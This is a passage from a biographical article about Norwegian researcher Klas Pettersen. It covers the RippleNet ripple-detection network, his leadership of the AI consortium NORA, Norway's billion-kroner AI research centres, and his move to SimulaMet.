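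Experiments have not settled the matter either. In a 2024 mouse study, described in The Transmitter's *New method reignites controversy over brain clearance during sleep*, researchers injected tracers directly into brain tissue and concluded that diffusion moves the waste. *Resolving the mysteries of brain clearance and immune surveillance*, a review by Kipnis, Benveniste and colleagues including Nedergaard and Iliff, treats inflow along arteries and multiple clearance routes as widely accepted but acknowledges continuing debate about the anatomical pathways. Another review, *The glymphatic–lymphatic axis*, lists transport within the tissue among the largely unresolved questions. Scientists still disagreed in September 2026, when Couch (2026) wrote about the controversy for dementia researchers in *Brain Drain*.

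### Finding ripples with a neural network

Pettersen also worked on RippleNet, a deep-learning program that finds sharp wave ripples in LFP recordings. The ripples, which researchers link to memory, are bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus that occur during sleep and rest and usually last less than a tenth of a second. Researchers usually find them by filtering the recording to about 150–250 hertz, marking the places where the signal exceeds a threshold, and checking each one by eye. Small ripples far outnumber large ones, so the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

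*RippleNet* (Hagen, Chambers and colleagues, 2021) uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its input is the unfiltered LFP from a single channel. The network was trained on mouse and rat recordings in which the 50 milliseconds around each known ripple time were labelled as a ripple. For every moment in a recording, it outputs the probability that a ripple is occurring, and the program reports peaks above a threshold.

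The researchers trained the network on 8,175 one-second segments and used another 400 for validation. The best version found 522 labelled ripples in the validation data, missed 36 and gave 43 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of ripples found), was 0.93 out of 1. This version processes the signal forwards and backwards, so it needs the signal that comes after each moment. A forward-only version would suit live experiments better but made more errors.

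The network did much worse on a ten-minute recording from a mouse not used in training. Judged against the labels, it found 78 of the 86 ripples but also gave 85 false alarms. Precision fell to 0.48 and the F1 score to 0.63. (The paper's discussion gives 104 false alarms, but the stated precision fits 85.) Every training and validation segment had contained at least one ripple, so the network was not trained on long stretches without ripples, and the validation score could not reveal this weakness.

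Hagen and colleagues found that the false alarms resembled the labelled ripples, so some may have been real ripples that the labels missed. This is weak evidence, because they had trained the network to pick out events that look like that. The mouse labels also came from the usual filter and threshold, followed by a manual check. The network may therefore have learned some of that method's biases, and users still have to judge the detections themselves.

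Neural networks have since become more common for this task. A 2025 study, *Ultraslow serotonin oscillations in the hippocampus delineate substates across NREM and waking*, used a network with eight input channels, four of them outside the hippocampus. By comparing channels, the network could distinguish ripples from movement noise and from fast oscillations that spread evenly across the channels. RippleNet can't make this comparison because it has only one input channel.

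### When Pettersen turned to machine learning

According to his Norway Summit biography, Pettersen used artificial intelligence, physics, mathematics and informatics at the Faculty of Medicine. This is the most direct evidence that he worked with AI before joining NORA, but the biography doesn't name a project, and his role at NORA gave him a reason to emphasize AI. His 2017 diffusion study was a physical simulation and didn't use machine learning.

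RippleNet appeared after Pettersen had changed careers. The University of Oslo's publication list for Espen Hagen dates the preprint to 2020 and the journal article to 2021, and the article lists NORA among the authors' affiliations. The researchers used TensorFlow 2.1, a version of Google's machine-learning library released in January 2020, so at least the final analysis took place after Pettersen had joined NORA. The project may have begun earlier, but it is unclear from the article when he became involved, and his place as fourth of six authors reveals little about what he did. RippleNet is evidence that he took part in machine-learning research while leading NORA, but it doesn't show that such research led him to the job.

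Pettersen's colleagues had started using machine learning earlier. In 2018, Hagen, Einevoll and Alexander Stasik, all later co-authors of RippleNet, presented work with two others on using deep learning to estimate the properties of simulated neural networks from LFPs. Pettersen was not an author, but he had published another LFP study with Hagen and Einevoll the year before. He may have come to machine learning through these colleagues, and his experience with programming and large simulations would have made it easier to learn.

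## Leading NORA, 2019–2025, and the move to SimulaMet

Six Norwegian universities and Simula announced NORA on 2 October 2018. *NORA*, an early notice from Simula about the consortium, lists the universities as Agder, Bergen, Oslo, Tromsø, OsloMet and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. *Is your research within artificial intelligence, machine learning, and robotics?*, a June 2021 article from Østfold University College, dates the formal founding to 21 November 2018. The first board elected Pinar Heggernes, a professor at the University of Bergen, as its chair. The University of Oslo was to host the secretariat, and the partners planned to advertise the general manager post as soon as they could.

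Pettersen was director of NORA by June 2019. Kjeminytt's *The role of UiB in NORA*, a notice to chemists at the University of Bergen, listed "Klas Pettersen, director of NORA" as the second speaker at a seminar planned for 21 June. His post at the Faculty of Medicine ended in 2019, so he probably started at NORA in the first half of that year.

### How the consortium works

NORA is legally part of the University of Oslo and has no separate legal personality. An undated copy of its statutes on the contract website Law Insider describes how the partners run it. Most of the money comes from annual membership fees. Each partner suggests whether it should count as large, medium or small, and the owners' meeting decides and sets the fees. The meeting takes place every year by the end of April, and each partner has one vote, whatever it pays. The meeting also elects a seven-member board, which carries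 out the meeting's decisions and supervises the CEO's secretariat.

Some of the rules prevent the host university from dominating. The chair of the board can't come from the University of Oslo as long as that university employs the staff, and the board must include people from different regions and from both large and small partners. Partners normally commit for four years at a time and must give a year's notice before leaving, which makes the income predictable.

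As CEO, Pettersen could organise joint activities, but he couldn't borrow money, and he needed the agreement of the owners' meeting to commit NORA to spending more than its income. Since NORA isn't a legal person, the University of Oslo presumably had to sign its contracts. The same division applies to the staff. The university's 2025 job advertisement *Research Coordinator at NORA* offered a post in its science faculty that reported to NORA's CEO. The secretariat then had seven regular staff and three temporary part-time employees, and served 17 institutions.

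### What NORA built

A year after the launch, NORA's nine partners agreed on a first joint strategy for AI, according to Simula's *NORA's 9 institutions have joined forces on AI with a new strategy*. NORA had 12 partners in June 2021, 16 in October 2023 and 17 in December 2025. The number of universities has stayed at eight since June 2021, so the later growth came from university colleges and research institutes.

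Østfold University College told its researchers that the benefits of membership included help with funding applications, seminars for doctoral students, and contact with start-up companies. It also said that most Norwegian universities did research on AI, but that their courses were scattered and hard for outside students to reach, and that nobody taught some parts of the subject.

NORA's research school was a response to this problem. It pools courses so that a doctoral student at a small institution can study something that nobody there teaches. In *Summer Time and the Living is Easy*, a CEO's message reposted on a blog, Pettersen (2022) reported that the Research Council of Norway had agreed to fund the school. He encouraged doctoral students to sign up for its courses, internships and stays abroad. By 2024 the Research Council expected doctoral candidates working on AI in companies to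 take part, according to slides from the University of Bergen (2024). A second school, for doctoral students who study the effects of AI on people, culture and society, received funding in March 2025, while Pettersen was still CEO. NORA announced on its home page in December 2025 that this second school was running.

NORA.startup connects researchers with young companies and the incubators that support them. Pettersen told Norway Summit in 2022 that the network included more than 30 AI start-ups. This figure shows interest in the network, but not whether the companies benefited from it. Nemonoor, a related EU-funded project, was meant to make algorithms from universities and institutes available to small businesses and the public sector. Digital Norway led the project, and NORA took part.

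NORA also expanded its international work. The European research network CLAIRE opened an Oslo office on 3 June 2021, hosted by NORA and responsible for the whole Nordic region. The office became the main organiser of the Nordic AI Meet, a conference for early-career researchers. In his 2022 message, Pettersen listed exchange agreements with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and a Helmholtz data science academy in Germany, and a collaboration with the national laboratories of the US Department of Energy.

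In the message, Pettersen highlighted *Nordic Machine Intelligence*, a journal less than a year old that charged neither authors nor readers. It had just been admitted to the first level of the Norwegian publication system, so universities would receive credit for articles in it. By 2025, NORA also belonged to Nordic AIR, a partnership with the leading academic AI centres or networks in Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden.

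It is difficult to say how much of this was Pettersen's own achievement. In the University of Bergen's *New Chair of the Board of AI Consortium*, Inge Jonassen, who succeeded Heggernes as chair, praised the "great team" that Pettersen led, but a new chair was unlikely to do otherwise. Pettersen credited the Norwegian research community and wrote that he was most proud that it had come together. The secretariat mainly contributed coordination, while the Research Council, the EU and the secretariat's partners supplied most of the money and much of the work.

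### Comparison with Sweden and Denmark

Norway's neighbours had put much more money into single AI programmes than Norway had. Pettersen (2023) compared the national efforts in *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries*, slides from 13 October 2023. Sweden's WASP, a programme for research, doctoral education and the recruitment of professors, had 6 billion Swedish kronor for the period from 2015 to at least 2031, or roughly 375 million a year. The Wallenberg family provided 4.9 billion of the total. A public research foundation and four private ones gave Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI more than 350 million Danish kroner over 13 years, or about 27 million a year.

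The slides list NORA's 16 partners and its councils for education, innovation and doctoral students, but give no budget. Even with a budget figure, a direct comparison would be unfair because WASP and the Danish centre fund research, while NORA mainly helps institutions work together. The figures reflect Norwegian research funding more than how well Pettersen ran the consortium.

Pettersen had written in his 2022 message that Norway had not seen investments like those of its neighbours. This was true of large, concentrated programmes, but Norway was already spending a good deal on AI through ordinary grants. *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet*, a Research Council presentation (Råd, 2023), put the council's existing AI portfolio at 700 million kroner a year.

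### Pettersen's public statements on AI

Pettersen's public statements are mostly about funding and cooperation. He told Norway Summit that AI was "the most important technology of our time", and argued in the 2022 message that a national AI effort depended mostly on human relationships rather than data or computing power. One would expect the head of a network to stress relationships, but they were also roughly what NORA could offer with a small staff.

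A statement about bias on CLAIRE's page is probably also Pettersen's. The first of the page's two quotations, which calls AI a global "game changer", is attributed to Morten Irgens, a board member of both CLAIRE and NORA. The second has no name, but Pettersen's portrait follows it. Its speaker says AI is in its early days, calls for collaboration between disciplines, and warns that algorithms "may reflect our values and biases", but doesn't suggest how developers should find or reduce bias.

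In his 2023 slides, Pettersen asked how the Nordic region can use AI to become more competitive "without compromising individual rights". He didn't answer the question in the slides or name a particular right or law. The question shows only that he thought the two aims could conflict.

The slides also quote Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had spoken at a US Senate hearing the month before. LeCun argued that not every model should be open, but that industry should build on an open basic model. Meta had released language models for others to use, so LeCun was defending his employer's strategy. Pettersen may have agreed with LeCun, since the slides quote nobody on the other side, but he may also have quoted him only to discuss his view. The slides contain no comment from Pettersen.

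His support for open publishing is much clearer, because he promoted a free journal. According to Østfold University College, NORA also supported transparent and testable algorithms, accessible training data and privacy protection. None of this is a position on whether companies should release their most capable models.

### The AI billion

On 7 September 2023 the government announced at least one billion kroner over five years for research on AI and digital technology. The research would cover the effects of AI on society, the technology itself, and its use in business, government and science. The Research Council, which had to decide how to distribute the money, received more than 110 written submissions, held meetings with 200 participants, and appointed an advisory group of 13 experts. The group included Pettersen and Olav Lysne, whom Pettersen later succeeded at SimulaMet.

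The group delivered its first advice on 15 November 2023. In the Research Council of Norway's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, it narrowed the subject from digital technology to AI and its supporting technologies. It warned that the billion alone would have a limited effect and should be used to attract other funding. It also wanted AI that was more accurate, easier to explain, less energy-intensive and able to measure its own uncertainty. It was particularly concerned about bias, partly because the training data of large models contained little Norwegian material.

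Two of the group's points closely fit Pettersen's background. The group recommended combining machine learning with knowledge from physics and mathematics, and it said that Norway's strong neuroscience had given rise to "NeuroAI", research that connects the study of brains with AI. However, all 13 members signed the advice, and it doesn't include who proposed each point.

In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, Irgens and Krogh feared that the government's plan would put too little weight on developing the technology and underestimate the cost. They also thought the plan focused too little on AI, and they called the national AI strategy of January 2020 a failure. Irgens had been on NORA's first board, so even people close to the consortium disagreed about national policy.

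The expert group submitted its second report on 20 December. According to University of Bergen's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens* (2024), a set of several research centres was only one of the options it described. The Research Council's board chose that option on 7 February 2024 and planned four to six centres with a total of 850 million kroner. Researchers sent in 122 outlines, as Research Council of Norway's *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024) reported, and later 50 full applications. In June 2025 the government announced six centres, each with up to 200 million kroner over five years. Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* gives their leaders and subjects:

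| Centre | Leaders | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | Barbara Wasson (University of Bergen) and Michalis Giannakos (NTNU) | Learning by people and machines together |
| Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | Arnoldo Frigessi (University of Oslo) | Accurate, interpretable and fair AI |
| Center for AI & Creativity (MishMash) | Alexander Refsum Jensenius (University of Oslo) | AI in creative work, including copyright |
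| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | Kostas Alexis (NTNU) | Robots that use AI |
| Norwegian Centre for Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI (SURE-AI) | Baltasar Beferull-Lozano (Simula) | Energy use, risk and ethics |
| Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions (AID) | Sebastien Gros (NTNU) and Signe Riemer-Sørensen (SINTEF) | Decision support in industry and infrastructure |

Six centres at 200 million kroner each could cost 1.2 billion, more than the 850 million planned in 2024. The budget evidently grew, because the research minister, Sigrun Aasland, later put the total for the centres at 1.3 billion.

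### Was Pettersen a "key contributor"?

Simula describes Pettersen as "a key contributor" to Norway's AI initiatives. The best evidence for this is that the Research Council chose him for the expert group, whose 13 members advised on the country's largest AI research initiative. He was in a good position to know what many institutions needed. The research school also supports the description, because the Research Council made it part of the training for doctoral candidates in industry.

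However, Tanja Storsul, not Pettersen, chaired the expert group, and two other members, Frigessi and Riemer-Sørensen, went on to lead centres. The Research Council's board decided how to spend the money after hearing from many people outside the group. It is also hard to credit Pettersen with the billion itself. He had called attention to the funding gap in 2022, but the government's decision was more likely a response to ChatGPT, which appeared a few months later and made AI a political priority in many countries.

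NORA also didn't represent the whole field. The published lists of partners in the six centres don't include it, although many of its members take part. NTNU, whose researchers lead or co-lead three of the centres, was not among NORA's 12 partners in June 2021 and had probably still not joined by 2025, since the number of member universities hadn't changed. Pettersen clearly contributed to national AI policy, but the evidence doesn't establish that he was a "key" contributor, at least for the AI billion.

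### SimulaMet and NORA since August 2025

Pettersen's move to SimulaMet took him from a network of independent institutions to a company with its own researchers. Simula owns 51 per cent of SimulaMet and OsloMet owns 49 per cent, according to Simula's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Both owners had helped found NORA, so they had worked with Pettersen for years. SimulaMet's website lists three research departments: communication systems, information technology management, and artificial intelligence. When Simula announced his appointment, Pettersen said that he knew the organisation well and that its research was "at the highest international level".

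SimulaMet's role in the national AI centres was already settled when Pettersen arrived. In June 2025, Simula announced that it would host SURE-AI and that SimulaMet would be a partner in AID and MishMash. Lysne, still SimulaMet's director, spoke for it in the announcement. Pettersen therefore inherited these projects, and his task has been to help carry them out. AID opened on 27 January 2026 (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*).

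Simula's *Annual report 2025* (2026) records that the Simula group won two of Norway's four national quantum centres in December 2025, after Pettersen took over at SimulaMet. This was a result for the whole group, and the report's account of it doesn't mention him or SimulaMet. There is little public record so far of his own decisions as director, which is not surprising so early in the job.

Michael Solvang had succeeded Pettersen as NORA's CEO by December 2025. In a Christmas message that month, Solvang wrote that Norway could still influence the direction of AI, and that this required national coordination. NORA's plans for 2026 included the research schools and the Nordic partnership, which both began under Pettersen.

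The government continued to involve NORA in its work on AI. In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, a speech at the consortium's annual conference on 18 June, government minister Aasland (2026) called NORA "an important coordinating body and a go-to for the government". Aasland also mentioned that NORA had joined an official delegation to Canada in March for talks on partnerships in AI, quantum technology and the Arctic.
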